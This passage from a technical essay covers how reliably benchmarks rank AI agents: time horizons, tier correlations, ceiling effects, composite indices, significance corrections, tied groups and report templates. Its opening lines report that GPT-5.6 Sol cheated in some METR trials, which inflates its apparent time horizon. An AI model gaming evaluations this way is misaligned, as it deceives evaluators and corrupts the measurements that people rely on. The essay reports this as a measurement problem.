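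Cheating can have an even larger effect. GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon is about 11 hours if trials in which it cheated count as failures, 71 hours if they are excluded and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. It would rank just behind Opus 4.6 under the first rule and ahead of every model in the table under the other two. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

### Whether easier proofs predict harder ones

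Shu and colleagues built MERLIN-Bench, which tests whether an agent can prove a claim to a program that checks it. Tier 1 has 36 tasks in which the agent submits a single piece of evidence. Tier 2 has 40 tasks in which the agent must answer a series of challenges from the checking program. Tier 3 has 24 tasks that use existing tools for checking proofs and software. Across eleven pairings of model and harness, the number of tasks solved in Tiers 1 and 2 together has a Spearman correlation of 0.834 with the number solved in Tier 3.

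This suggests that the ranking of models mostly carries over to practical tasks, but not that easy tasks predict the hardest ones. Tier 2 is the hardest, with an average success rate of 28%, compared with 39% for Tier 3 and 53% for Tier 1. The correlation between Tier 1 and Tier 2 scores, calculated from the published results, is only 0.56. Tier 3 scores correlate more strongly with Tier 2 (0.86) than with Tier 1 (0.66).

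The correlation is weak partly because eight of the eleven agents solved between 16 and 20 Tier 1 tasks, so a difference of one or two tasks can change their order. Some of these agents are much further apart on Tier 2. For example, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Luna both solved 16 Tier 1 tasks, but Luna solved ten Tier 2 tasks and Kimi solved three.

Tier 2 also seems to require the ability to carry out a long exchange without procedural mistakes. GPT-5.6 Terra made such mistakes in 45% of its Tier 2 trials, and Sol in 17.5%. In seven tasks, Terra found the right method but still failed. When Shu and colleagues gave Terra practical advice, such as recording the checker's messages and leaving time for the final submission, its successes rose from 9 to 14. General hints about the mathematics left the total at 9, although Terra chose an adequate method more often. Each kind of advice was tested in only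 one run, so some of this difference may be luck, but it shows how a model could do well on easy proofs and fall behind on harder ones.

The leader also changes between tiers. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 24 tasks in Tier 2, compared with 13 for Claude Sonnet 5, but Sonnet led by 19 to 14 in Tier 3. We can't attribute this reversal to difficulty alone, because the tiers also contain different kinds of tasks, and Sol ran in Codex while Sonnet ran in Claude Code.

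### Tasks that everyone or no one solves

A task doesn't help rank models if all of them solve it or none do. When most tasks are too easy, scores bunch together near the top (a ceiling effect), and when most are too hard, they bunch near the bottom (a floor effect). Shu and colleagues' experiments include both. On 18 simplified tasks, Luna, Terra and Sol solved 17, 17 and 18, although Sol solves more than twice as many Tier 2 tasks as either of the others. On 18 Tier 1 tasks, Terra solved 10 and Sol solved 12 with tools, but each solved only two without them.

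The Rasch model shows how much information is lost near the ceiling. If two models have almost the same ability, the expected gap between them on a task is roughly the difference in ability times p(1 − p), where p is their success rate. Given the random variation in the results, the number of tasks needed to detect that difference is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)). An evaluator therefore needs about five times as many tasks at a success rate of 95% or 5% as at 50%.

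METR's suite has reached this ceiling. Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. METR (2026) reported that even after an expansion in January, relatively few tasks were beyond the latest models. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this shortage of hard tasks makes the confidence intervals very wide and similar models hard to tell apart. For Opus 4.6, the upper end of the interval for the 50% horizon is eleven times the lower end.

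In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update on newer models. It adds tasks that are more open-ended or would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Such a task shows a limit that the models share, but counting useful designs cannot rank them.

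Benchmark builders also remove tasks that have become too easy, as the Terminal-Bench team did for version 4.0. If two models both solve the same k of N tasks every time, removing those k tasks multiplies the gap between their success rates by N/(N − k). With 10 such tasks out of 100, a lead of 4 points becomes about 4.4. The lead is no more certain than before, because the models' results still differ on the same tasks.

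Removing tasks can change the order of two models if only one of them solved those tasks. Suppose a new model solves 60 of 100 tasks and an older one solves 59. If the evaluator removes two tasks that all new models solve but the older one fails, the older model leads by 59 to 58.

Removing tasks that two models both always solve can even reverse their ranking, if the overall score gives each domain equal weight. Suppose there are two domains of 20 tasks each. Model A leads by two tasks in the first (10 points) and model B leads by three in the second (15 points), so B is ahead by 2.5 points overall. If the evaluator removes ten tasks that both always solve from the first domain, A's lead there doubles to 20 points, which puts A ahead by 2.5 points overall.

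Removing tasks that no model solves does not change the ranking when every task counts equally, but these tasks may start to separate models as the models improve. Some may also be faulty, like the Terminal-Bench task sam-cell-seg, which no agent passed until the maintainers repaired it.

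## Combining several benchmarks into one number

Few buyers have a benchmark that matches all the work they want a model to do. A composite index combines scores from several benchmarks into one number, which they can use as a default. It is a good default if models that do well on those benchmarks also do well on other work.

### The case for one number

Most benchmarks rank models in similar orders. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

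Factor analysis estimates hidden quantities that would explain such correlations, and one usually dominates. The dominant factor accounted for at least 75% of the variance in the two Artificial Analysis datasets mentioned earlier, and for 65.6% in an earlier analysis reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the leading component accounts for only about half of the variance, but the dataset had many gaps that Epoch filled with estimates.

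For a buyer, the more useful test is whether an index predicts results on a benchmark it doesn't contain. On Zhu's benchmarks of paid work and tool use, a model's average score on the other eleven benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in scores, compared with 46% for release timing and scale alone.

These predictions typically missed by 0.47 standard deviations of the scores. If the errors for two models are independent, the predicted gap between them is typically off by about 0.47 × √2, or 0.67 standard deviations. If the errors are also normally distributed, a model predicted to lead by a full standard deviation would finish behind only 7% of the time, but one predicted to lead by 0.2 standard deviations would finish behind 38% of the time. An index therefore separates strong models from weak ones much more reliably than it orders models with similar scores.

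### Two ways to build an index

The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of benchmark scores (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In version 4.1, half the weight came from three agent benchmarks: GDPval-AA v2 for office work (20%), Terminal-Bench 2.1 (16%) and τ³-Bench Banking (14%). The other half came from seven tests of knowledge, science and reading.

The weights and benchmarks change often, so scores from different versions are not comparable. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 63 at the start of September 2026, but 51 in version 4.3, which was released the same month with several new or upgraded benchmarks.

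The Epoch Capabilities Index instead estimates each model's ability from Epoch AI's collection of 41 benchmarks. For each benchmark, an S-shaped curve relates ability to the expected score, as in the Rasch model, except that the slope can differ between benchmarks. The curves put all benchmarks on one scale, so models can be compared even if they weren't tested on the same ones. Epoch AI requires at least four scores per model and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

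Ranking models on agent trials alone gives a similar order to Epoch's. *Messier* (2026) fits a Rasch model to trials from many agent benchmarks and ranks 74 models. Its ranking has a Spearman correlation of 0.84 with Epoch's. It keeps only the best harness for each model on each benchmark, so the comparison gives little information about how models rank in a shared harness.

### Nine models on nine agent benchmarks

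*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 trials cost about $40,000. Previously, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of these models in the same harness.

Kapoor and colleagues plotted accuracy against cost and marked the frontier, the agents with the best accuracy for their price. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on the frontier for seven of the nine benchmarks, GPT-5 and o4-mini (at low reasoning effort) for four each, and DeepSeek R1 for none. An agent that is more accurate than all the others is always on the frontier, so GPT-5 had the outright lead in accuracy on at most four benchmarks and DeepSeek R1 on none.

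Claude Opus 4.1, the most expensive model, reached the frontier only on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research. It probably had the highest accuracy there, since the most expensive model can be on the frontier only if it beats all the cheaper ones. Many of Gemini 2.0 Flash's places on the frontier are probably due to its price, which was less than a hundredth of Opus 4.1's per token.

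Raising the reasoning effort lowered accuracy or left it unchanged in 21 of 36 comparisons. The abstract describes this as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", but the 21 include ties. Even if there were no ties and effort made no difference, accuracy would fall in at least 21 of 36 comparisons about a fifth of the time. Some of the benchmarks have 50 tasks or fewer, so a single task can decide whether accuracy rises or falls. Although the result is good evidence that more effort doesn't reliably help, it only weakly supports the claim that more effort hurts.

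The average over such a set of benchmarks still depends on the harnesses. On Online Mind2Web, a web navigation benchmark, Claude models did better in the Browser-Use harness and OpenAI models did better in SeeAct.

### More benchmarks or more tasks

A composite can produce a more reliable ranking than one benchmark with the same number of tasks. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, showed this with a later version of the leaderboard's data, covering 54 models (with each reasoning setting counted separately) and 13 harnesses. They define reliability as the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between models:

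reliability = V / (V + H/h + B/b + T/N)

V is the variance between models that persists across conditions. H, B and T are the variances from advantages a model has only in a particular harness, benchmark or task, and T also includes luck. The evaluator uses h harnesses, b benchmarks and N tasks in total. Adding tasks to one benchmark shrinks only T/N, while adding the same number of tasks across new benchmarks also shrinks B/b.

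Hardy and colleagues project that spreading the same task budget over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. They estimate that running 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 and cost $8,144, whereas running the full set costs more than $47,000. Even with all the data, many neighbouring models are about equally likely to be in either order.

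### The leaders in late 2026

The order of the top models differs between benchmarks. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* page lists the top three entries on 19 other leaderboards, as of late November 2026. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 hold the top three places on three of them.

| Benchmark | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibraryDesignBench (designing code libraries) | 48.9% | 45.1% | 47.5% |
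| Senior SWE-bench (senior-level software work) | 39.3% | 36.8% | 34.7% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific workflows) | 63.3% | 68.1% | 40.0% |
| Average | 50.5% | 50.0% | 40.7% |

Opus 5.5 is ahead of Fable 5.1 on all three benchmarks, but its lead over GPT-6 Astra depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. Astra would move ahead of Opus if Terminal-Bench-Science made up 40% of the score instead of a third. Fable trails Astra overall only because of that benchmark. On the other two, Fable averages 41.1% and Astra 41.0%.

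The list has no error bars and rarely names the harness. It does name the harness for LibraryDesignBench, where Snorkel AI gives Astra 45.1% in mini-SWE and 44.1% in Codex. Snorkel's figures for leaderboards that others run can also differ slightly from the originals. For Terminal-Bench 3.0, Snorkel lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 34.6% and Claude Fable 5 at 34.1%, while Terminal-Bench's own site has 34.4% and 33.8%.

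Vals AI tested all three models on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in the same harness, Terminus 2. Opus 5.5 and Astra nearly tied, and Fable 5.1 scored 85.0%, less than three points behind them. These gaps are too small to rank the three. Newer versions are also close on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, where Snorkel lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 46.9% and Qwen 4 at 46.7%.

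None of these Claude or Astra models appears in the top three on Snorkel's five boards for business work, which cover revenue operations, finance, insurance underwriting, manufacturing and law. Grok 4.7 leads in underwriting and Gemini 4 Argon in law. The short lists don't show which other models Snorkel tested, so we can't conclude that Opus or Astra would do worse. But an insurer has good reason to try other models as well as the overall favourites.

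### Three methods, three winners

The method of combining scores can change which model ranks first, even when everyone agrees on the scores. Suppose models A, B and C each attempt three benchmarks with the same number of tasks. The curves were already fitted to results from many earlier models, with a difficulty of 0 for every benchmark and a slope of 1 for coding, 1 for support and 3 for research. The scores are invented.

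| Model | Coding | Support | Research | Average score | Average rank | Fitted ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 45% | **61.7%** | 2.33 | 0.09 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 50% | 56.7% | **1.67** | 0.07 |
| C | 50% | 55% | 60% | 55.0% | 2.00 | **0.13** |

A has the highest average because of its 30-point lead in coding. Averaging ranks ignores the size of that lead, so B wins by never finishing last. C has the highest fitted ability, which is the value that solves

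Σ slope × (actual score − expected score) = 0

where the sum runs over the three benchmarks. A steeper curve separates models of similar ability more sharply, so research counts three times as much as each of the others. If all the slopes were equal, fitted ability would give the same order as the average score.

A plain average is best when the points matter and the weights match the buyer's work. It is unreliable when models have run different benchmarks. If A had skipped research, its average would rise to 70% without any change in the model. A fitted ability can correct for missing benchmarks, provided that a single ability explains the scores. It explains A's scores poorly, because no single ability would predict both 90% in coding and 50% in support when the two benchmarks have the same curve relating ability to score.

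Hardy and colleagues compared fitted ability with the plain average on their data, where only nine of the 54 models had run every benchmark. They checked each ranking against four agent benchmarks from outside the set. Kendall's tau averaged 0.79 for fitted ability and 0.46 for the plain average. Without ties, about 89% and 73% of pairs of models would be in the same order. Each check involved only 6 to 20 models and the confidence intervals overlap, but fitted ability did better on all four benchmarks.

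The fit is also imprecise for models that score close to a benchmark's maximum. In a simple simulation of Epoch's index, *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates an uncertainty of about 4 points for a model that scores 95%, compared with 0.75 points for a model that scores further from the maximum.

### How a third model can reverse the other two

Another problem with averaging ranks is that the order of two models can depend on which other models are in the table. In this example, P beats Q on three benchmarks and loses on two, and then a third model, R, is added.

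| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on each of benchmarks 1 to 3 | 70% | 65% | 50% |
| Score on each of benchmarks 4 and 5 | 50% | 56% | 53% |
| Average score | 62.0% | 61.4% | 51.2% |
| Average rank without R | 1.4 | 1.6 | – |
| Average rank with R | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

Adding R moves Q ahead of P, even though R finishes last overall and the scores of P and Q have not changed. On benchmarks 4 and 5, R ranks between Q and P, which pushes P down to third. On the other three, R ranks below both, so their ranks stay the same.

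Ranks can also exaggerate tiny differences. In September 2026, Snorkel's leaderboard for Senior SWE-bench ranked four models 1 to 4 even though they all scored 34.7%. A composite score based on those ranks would have treated the first and fourth models as three places apart.

Comparing models two at a time, by counting the benchmarks on which each beats the other, keeps other models from affecting the result, but it may not produce a ranking. If three benchmarks order the models P-Q-R, Q-R-P and R-P-Q, then P beats Q on two of them, Q beats R on two, and R beats P on two.

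Adding a model can change the fitted abilities of other models, because the new results alter the estimated curves, but it doesn't change their average scores on fixed benchmarks. Epoch notes that its values may shift slightly even for models whose own data stay the same.

### Behaviours that a general ranking misses

Most evidence for a common factor comes from tests of whether a model can solve a task. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) instead studied what agents do when nobody gives them a clear task. They had ten models work in folders of realistic public-service records, such as hospital staffing plans, with prompts like "Do what you want." For comparison, they used the same prompts with an almost empty folder.

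The ranking of models by how often they produced something, such as a file or a task they set themselves, had a Spearman correlation of 0.79 between the two settings. The correlation was only 0.19 for the ranking by how often they read the available files.

| Model | Produced something, empty folder | Produced something, public-service folders |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 98.7% | 90.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.3% | 33.9% |
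| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.7% | 32.2% |
| Mistral Small | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Six other models | 0% | 0% to 18.3% |

Even the 0.79 is weaker evidence than it looks. The same three models lead in both settings, but the empty-folder test could not rank six of the ten models because they all scored zero. The 0.19 may partly reflect a poor measure, because the empty folder had only two files to read beyond the introductory ones, while the others had nine to eleven. It therefore shows that this test couldn't predict reading habits, but doesn't prove that those habits vary by setting.

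The ranking that carried over was also a poor guide to quality. More than half of Apertus's open-ended trials in the public-service folders produced only boilerplate. The researchers' university chose Mistral Small as its admissions advice assistant, although it was one of the least productive models, because none of its files contradicted the records or consisted of boilerplate.

A general index may not help with safety either. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compares 18 models on agent-safety benchmarks and reports a median correlation of 0.22 between benchmarks. It finds no common factor distinguishable from chance, though 18 models are too few to rule one out. Small samples can also show correlations that disappear when more models are added. Two of the safety measures had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models and 0.02 across all 18.

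### When an index is enough

An index is enough to draw up a shortlist for varied work, or to choose between models that are far apart on it. It works best for jobs similar to its benchmarks. Epoch's analysis found a dominant first component and a smaller second one. Claude models scored high on the second, which was associated with better results on agent tasks and worse ones on mathematics and vision. Epoch suggests that the first component may arise because models have one underlying ability, or because developers train separately for every skill that customers want. If the second explanation is closer to the truth, a high index score is weaker evidence of how well a model will do a job that developers haven't trained for.

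An index can mislead a buyer even when it correctly shows general progress. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored six points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the Intelligence Index but about 45 Elo points lower on GDPval-AA v2, where Elo ratings come from head-to-head comparisons. A company whose work resembles the tasks in GDPval-AA v2 should compare the two models' scores on that benchmark before upgrading.

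When contemporary models have nearly equal index scores, buyers need another way to choose between them. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53 in September 2026, but Astra led by 59% to 52% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and cost $3.26 per task, compared with $7.63 for Fable. Those two comparisons are more useful than the tied index scores to a buyer who needs a model for command-line work.

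## Deciding whether one agent outranks another and reporting it

Huang proposes a fixed procedure for deciding whether the higher-scoring of two agents run on the same tasks is really better. The procedure ends in one of five verdicts. Evaluators can also apply it to published results if those results are detailed enough.

### From a claim to a verdict

The first step is to state the claim exactly, naming the two agents, the mix of tasks, and the person or program that decides whether a trial succeeded. "A solves more of these 500 tasks than B" can be true while "A would solve more than B if every code repository counted equally" is false, and vice versa.

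Next, the evaluator checks that both agents have results for every kind of task the claim covers. If one agent never attempted the image-based tasks, the evaluator can't tell from the existing data which agent is better on a mix that includes them, and must collect more data or narrow the claim.

The evaluator then calculates the gap under the chosen task weights, with a 95% interval. Huang uses a bootstrap for the interval, which means drawing a new set of tasks at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and recalculating the gap. This is done many times, and the spread of the results gives the interval.

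Finally, the decision needs a margin, the smallest gap that would matter in practice. Huang uses 2 points unless there is a better figure, such as one based on the cost of switching. An agent wins only if the whole interval is on its side of zero and its measured lead is at least the margin. A lead of 2.5 points with an interval from 0.3 to 4.7 therefore counts as a win, although the true lead could be smaller than 2 points.

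Huang checks the possible verdicts in the order of this table and reports the first that applies.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Unsupported | One agent has no results for part of the task mix |
| Verifier-sensitive | Expert grades and automatic grades pick different winners |
| Underpowered | The interval includes zero, or the gap is smaller than the margin |
| Target-sensitive | Changing the task weights reverses the published order, or shifts the gap by clearly more than the margin |
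| Stable | None of the other verdicts applies |

The name "underpowered" can mislead, because a pair whose true gap is half a point will usually keep this verdict however much data the evaluator collects.

Huang tested the procedure on simulated pairs of agents whose correct verdict was known, with 300 simulations for each verdict. The procedure was right in 95.7% to 100% of simulations, though the cases were designed to have clear answers. A simpler rule that ignored uncertainty did worse. In 47 of 300 simulations where one agent was better at everything, it gave the wrong verdict that the order depended on the task mix.

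### Two agents at 79.2% and 78.8%

SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from 12 code repositories, some of which supply many more tasks than others. Huang compared the published ranking with one in which each repository counts equally, and found that two agents near the top change places.

| Agent | Share of tasks solved | Repositories weighted equally | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live-SWE-agent with Claude 4.5 Opus | 79.2% | 76.8% | 69.0% to 83.3% |
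| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 78.0% | 69.4% to 84.6% |

The verdict on this pair is "underpowered" because the reweighted gap of 1.2 points is below the 2-point margin. The reversal doesn't make the pair target-sensitive, since the data can't establish an order under the new weights. The two intervals also overlap almost completely, but overlap alone would not justify the verdict, because a paired comparison can give a much narrower interval for the gap.

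Equal weighting also makes the scores less precise, because a repository with few tasks counts as much as one with many. The intervals in the table are about 15 points wide, but they would be about 7 points wide for the plain share of tasks solved.

Of the 45 pairs formed by the top ten agents, Huang found 5 stable, 1 target-sensitive and 39 underpowered. Reweighting shifted the measured gap by at least 2 points in 31 pairs, but in nearly all of these the shift is too uncertain to establish a new order. Someone who looked only at the scores would therefore think the order depends more on the repositories than the evidence can show.

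### Correcting for 45 comparisons

Even the five stable pairs are doubtful, because they come from 45 separate tests. When two agents are equally good, a 95% interval still excludes zero 5% of the time. If all ten agents were equally good, at least one pair would look different around 60% of the time.

Unless a single pair was named in advance, anyone who searches the top ten for differences, or claims that the leader beats all the rest, has to correct for multiple comparisons. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For all 45 pairs among the top ten, 5% becomes 0.11%, and a gap must exceed about 3.3 standard errors instead of 1.96. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It tests the clearest gap at 5%/45, the next at 5%/44 and so on, and stops at the first one that fails.

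Huang instead widened all 45 intervals together, based on the largest error among them in each bootstrap sample. All of the corrected intervals included zero. Dong and colleagues used Holm's method on a later version of the same leaderboard, with the original task weights, and also found no significant difference in any of the 45 pairs. The top ten on Terminal-Bench 2.0 gave the same result.

On SWE-bench, the standard error of the gap between two agents' scores is typically about 1.8 points, so even the clearest pair would need a gap of about 5.9 points to pass the significance test. But first and tenth place were only 3.6 points apart.

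Rankings of more varied agents hold up much better. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares 1,225 pairs of agents and ranks a pair only when the interval for the gap between them excludes zero. With an error rate of 20% per pair, it ranks 69% of the pairs. It still ranks half after a correction that limits the expected share of wrong orderings among the ranked pairs to 20%. Huang also found that the order of all 66 pairs among the top twelve agents on the Open Agent leaderboard was stable. But that leaderboard publishes only totals, so the calculation leaves out the uncertainty from individual tasks.

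### Winners that depend on the grader or the price

AgentRewardBench is a collection of trials by four web agents in which human experts judged success. One agent, Llama 3.3, has no results on the image-based tasks of VisualWebArena, so all four can be compared only on the other three groups of tasks. When those groups are weighted equally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a success rate of 30.0% and GPT-4o has 27.6%.

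When GPT-4o-mini is the grader, GPT-4o comes first instead. GPT-4o-mini passed 18.0% of the trials that the experts failed, while the benchmarks' own automatic checks failed 42.3% of the trials that the experts passed. Such errors would not change the order if they affected all agents equally, but each of these graders reversed one of the six pairs of agents. Claude's lead over GPT-4o is small and their intervals overlap, so a modest difference in grading is enough to reverse it.

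Experts don't have to grade every task. Huang used expert grades on some tasks to correct the automatic grades on others. The corrected average success rates were within 0.1 percentage points of the 27.8% average from expert grades. An accurate average doesn't guarantee that the agents are ranked correctly, so two agents with close scores may still both need expert grades.

On tau2-bench, Huang compared four agents that had attempted the airline, retail and telecom tasks. All six pairwise comparisons were underpowered. Using pass@4 instead of pass@1 raised every agent's score by 18 to 20 points, so the ranking could hardly change. The test mode matters more. o4-mini's score varied by 57 points between telecom modes, so comparing one model's score in an easy mode with another's in a hard mode doesn't show which model is better.

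Price changed the choice of agent. Huang scored each agent as

utility = success rate − λ × cost per trial in dollars

where λ is the amount of success a buyer would give up to save a dollar. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the highest utility when λ is small, and o4-mini overtakes it at λ = 0.0514. Dividing 1 by λ gives the value of a success in dollars, so o4-mini is the better choice for anyone to whom a completed task is worth less than about $19. This threshold is only a rough guide because it depends on a gap in success rates that the data can't resolve.

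### Tied groups instead of single ranks

Most leaderboards aren't precise enough to justify numbering ten agents from 1 to 10. Dong and colleagues instead sort agents into tied groups. They go down the ranking and start a new group whenever an agent is significantly worse than the leader of the current group. They estimate how large a gap luck can produce by repeatedly shuffling the agents' results within each task. The test accounts for all the comparisons, so the chance of making even one false split stays at about 5%.

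This method puts the top ten on SWE-bench Verified into one group, and does the same for Terminal-Bench 2.0. It divides the top ten on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, into two groups. The method can separate agents when the gaps between their scores are large enough. It split ten SWE-bench entries spaced 5.7 points apart into ten groups.

The groups are uncertain. When Dong and colleagues drew new samples of SWE-bench tasks, the top ten agents formed two groups in 59% of the samples. The groups also depend on the tests used for grading. With the original tests, 23 of the top 30 agents were in the first group, but stricter tests reduced that group to five.

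*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) also recommends groups, but warns that agents in the same group are not necessarily equal. The leading agents on SWE-bench Verified all solve the same 285 tasks and all fail the same 51, so only the other 164 can distinguish them.

Group boundaries can also be misleading. Suppose A is significantly better than C, but B is not clearly different from either. A and B form the first group and C starts the second, although nothing separates B from C. A range of possible ranks avoids this problem. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) gives the rule for K agents:

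best possible rank = 1 + number of agents shown to be better

worst possible rank = K − number of agents shown to be worse

In the example, A's rank is 1 or 2, B's is anywhere from 1 to 3, and C's is 2 or 3.

Both methods need standard errors that account for related tasks. Tasks from one repository often succeed or fail together, so ten of them provide less information than ten unrelated tasks. In a simulation in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, eight equally good agents attempted ten tasks from each of 40 repositories. Treating all 400 tasks as unrelated produced at least one false difference between agents in 18.8% of cases. Resampling whole repositories instead of single tasks can avoid this.

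### A report with the numbers filled in

Most published scores lack the information these checks need. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined about 100,000 results from 635 benchmarks. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure were missing at least one basic setting, such as the temperature or the output length limit. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers can rarely check a score against a second source.

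Existing schemes for documenting evaluations include *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025), which covers who ran an evaluation and when, what it tests, what it consists of, how it works and how reliable it is. A comparison of agents also needs to include the details that can change their order. The example below is a short report on three invented agents, starting with the set-up.

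| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Agents | Models A, B and C, each at its recommended temperature and high reasoning effort, in version 1.4 of one shared harness |
| Tasks | Version 2.1.0 of the benchmark, with 200 tasks |
| Limits per trial | Two hours, 16 GB of memory, 64,000 output tokens |
| Runs | Five per agent (1,000 trials each), a number fixed in advance |
| Grader | The benchmark's own tests |
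| Counting rule | Rerun trials that the test bed interrupted; count all other unfinished trials as failures |
| Claim | Success rate on the benchmark's own mix of tasks |
| Margin | 2 points |

The results table gives the unfinished trials by cause and the success rate in each domain.

| Result | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished trials | 955 | 970 | 940 |
| Timeouts | 25 | 14 | 40 |
| Crashes caused by the agent | 10 | 8 | 15 |
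| Provider failures | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Refusals | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Reruns after test-bed faults | 12 | 9 | 11 |
| Coding (100 tasks) | 80% | 73% | 60% |
| Customer support (60 tasks) | 60% | 67% | 50% |
| Data analysis (40 tasks) | 65% | 64% | 50% |
| Success rate | 71.0% | 69.4% | 55.0% |
| Success rate of finished trials | 74.3% | 71.5% | 58.5% |
| pass^5 | 52% | 49% | 33% |
| Cost per trial | $1.90 | $0.60 | $0.35 |
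| Tied group | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The last table gives the evidence for the groups. The standard errors are 2.4 points for A against B and 2.6 points for the other two pairs. The intervals include a Bonferroni correction for three comparisons.

| Pair | Gap (points) | Corrected 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.6 | −4.1 to 7.3 | Underpowered |
| A and C | 16.0 | 9.8 to 22.2 | Stable |
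| B and C | 14.4 | 8.2 to 20.6 | Stable |

A and B share first place, and C is third. A and B both lead C in every domain, so no change in the task mix would put C ahead on these scores. A's lead over B is also sensitive to the task mix, since moving 11.4% of the weight from coding to customer support would eliminate it (a sign-flip distance of 0.23). Leaving out unfinished trials would not change the ranking.

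The evaluator should also publish a file with one row for each agent and task, as Ndzomga (2026) recommends in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*. Without that file, other people can't make a paired comparison or apply different weights to the tasks.

### What cheaper tests lose

Repeating runs to tell closely matched agents apart is expensive. According to figures in *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a single pass through SWE-bench Verified costs $715 with Claude 5 and $760 with GPT-5.5 in the OpenHands harness. A 2-point gap typically requires nine runs of each agent, which would cost $13,300 in total at those prices, while a 1-point gap requires 36 runs of each, for a total of $53,100.

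Running only the most informative tasks can save money. Ndzomga keeps tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, which removes 44% to 70% of the tasks, depending on the benchmark. The shortened benchmarks rank agents much as the full ones do, with average rank correlations above 0.9.

The method succeeds partly because the agents differ so much. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, it keeps 39 of 89 tasks and gives a correlation of 0.980, but 39 random tasks give the same correlation on average. Choosing tasks by difficulty helps more on CORE-Bench Hard, where the correlation is 0.90, compared with 0.78 for random tasks. When Ndzomga tested the selection methods on held-out harnesses, even the best method for each benchmark put about one pair in ten in the wrong order on average. Pairs with close scores are the most likely to be misordered.

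The approach also needs results from at least five to ten agents on the full benchmark, and it fails when too few tasks are of medium difficulty. SciCode, a test of scientific programming, has only four such tasks out of 65.

Scores on tasks selected for success rates near 50% are a poor guide to scores on the whole benchmark. In *Evaluating More with Less*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) estimated scores on SWE-bench Verified from a fifth of its tasks. Estimates from the tasks with success rates closest to 50% were typically off by 12.6 points, compared with 3.3 points for random tasks. The best method for this benchmark had an error of 1.8 points. It sorts tasks into categories by features such as repository and length, then takes one from each category in turn. With GPT 5.2 Codex, it cut the cost from $225 to $47, and its estimate differed from the full score by 0.8 points.

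That is accurate enough to show roughly how good an agent is, but not to rank adjacent agents near the top of SWE-bench Verified, whose scores typically differ by 0.2 to 0.4 points. The same method also did much worse than random choice on a set of programming contest problems, with an error of 13.8 points compared with 4.2 for random choice.

Conn designed DeltaSelect for developers who want to know whether a change has improved their own agent. It starts from DeepSWE, a set of 113 coding tasks that 50 combinations of model and reasoning effort had each attempted four times. For each task, the method randomly picks one of each combination's four attempts and correlates the results with the combinations' scores on the full benchmark. It repeats this 10,000 times and ranks the tasks by the fifth percentile of the correlation, so that a task must be informative in nearly every draw to rank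 high. Then it goes down the list and selects the tasks that fit the budget. To get more information from each attempt, it counts the share of new tests passed, not just whether all of them passed.

Only 22 of the 113 tasks reached a correlation of 0.5 by this standard. Conn estimates that running nine tasks once, for $113, would be enough to separate Claude Opus 5 from Gemini 3.6 Flash, while the full set of trials cost $3,064. But Conn chose these two models because the full benchmark separates them by 20.3 points. A gap a tenth as large takes about a hundred times as much data, which would cost more than the full benchmark. The estimate also comes from the same data Conn used to select the tasks, and Conn hasn't shown that the selected tasks work better than random ones at the same price.

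During development, Conn revised an agent's instructions and ran the old and new versions on eight tasks. The new version cost less on all eight, saving 58% in total, which is unlikely to be luck. It also scored 5.9 points higher, but in such a small test a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

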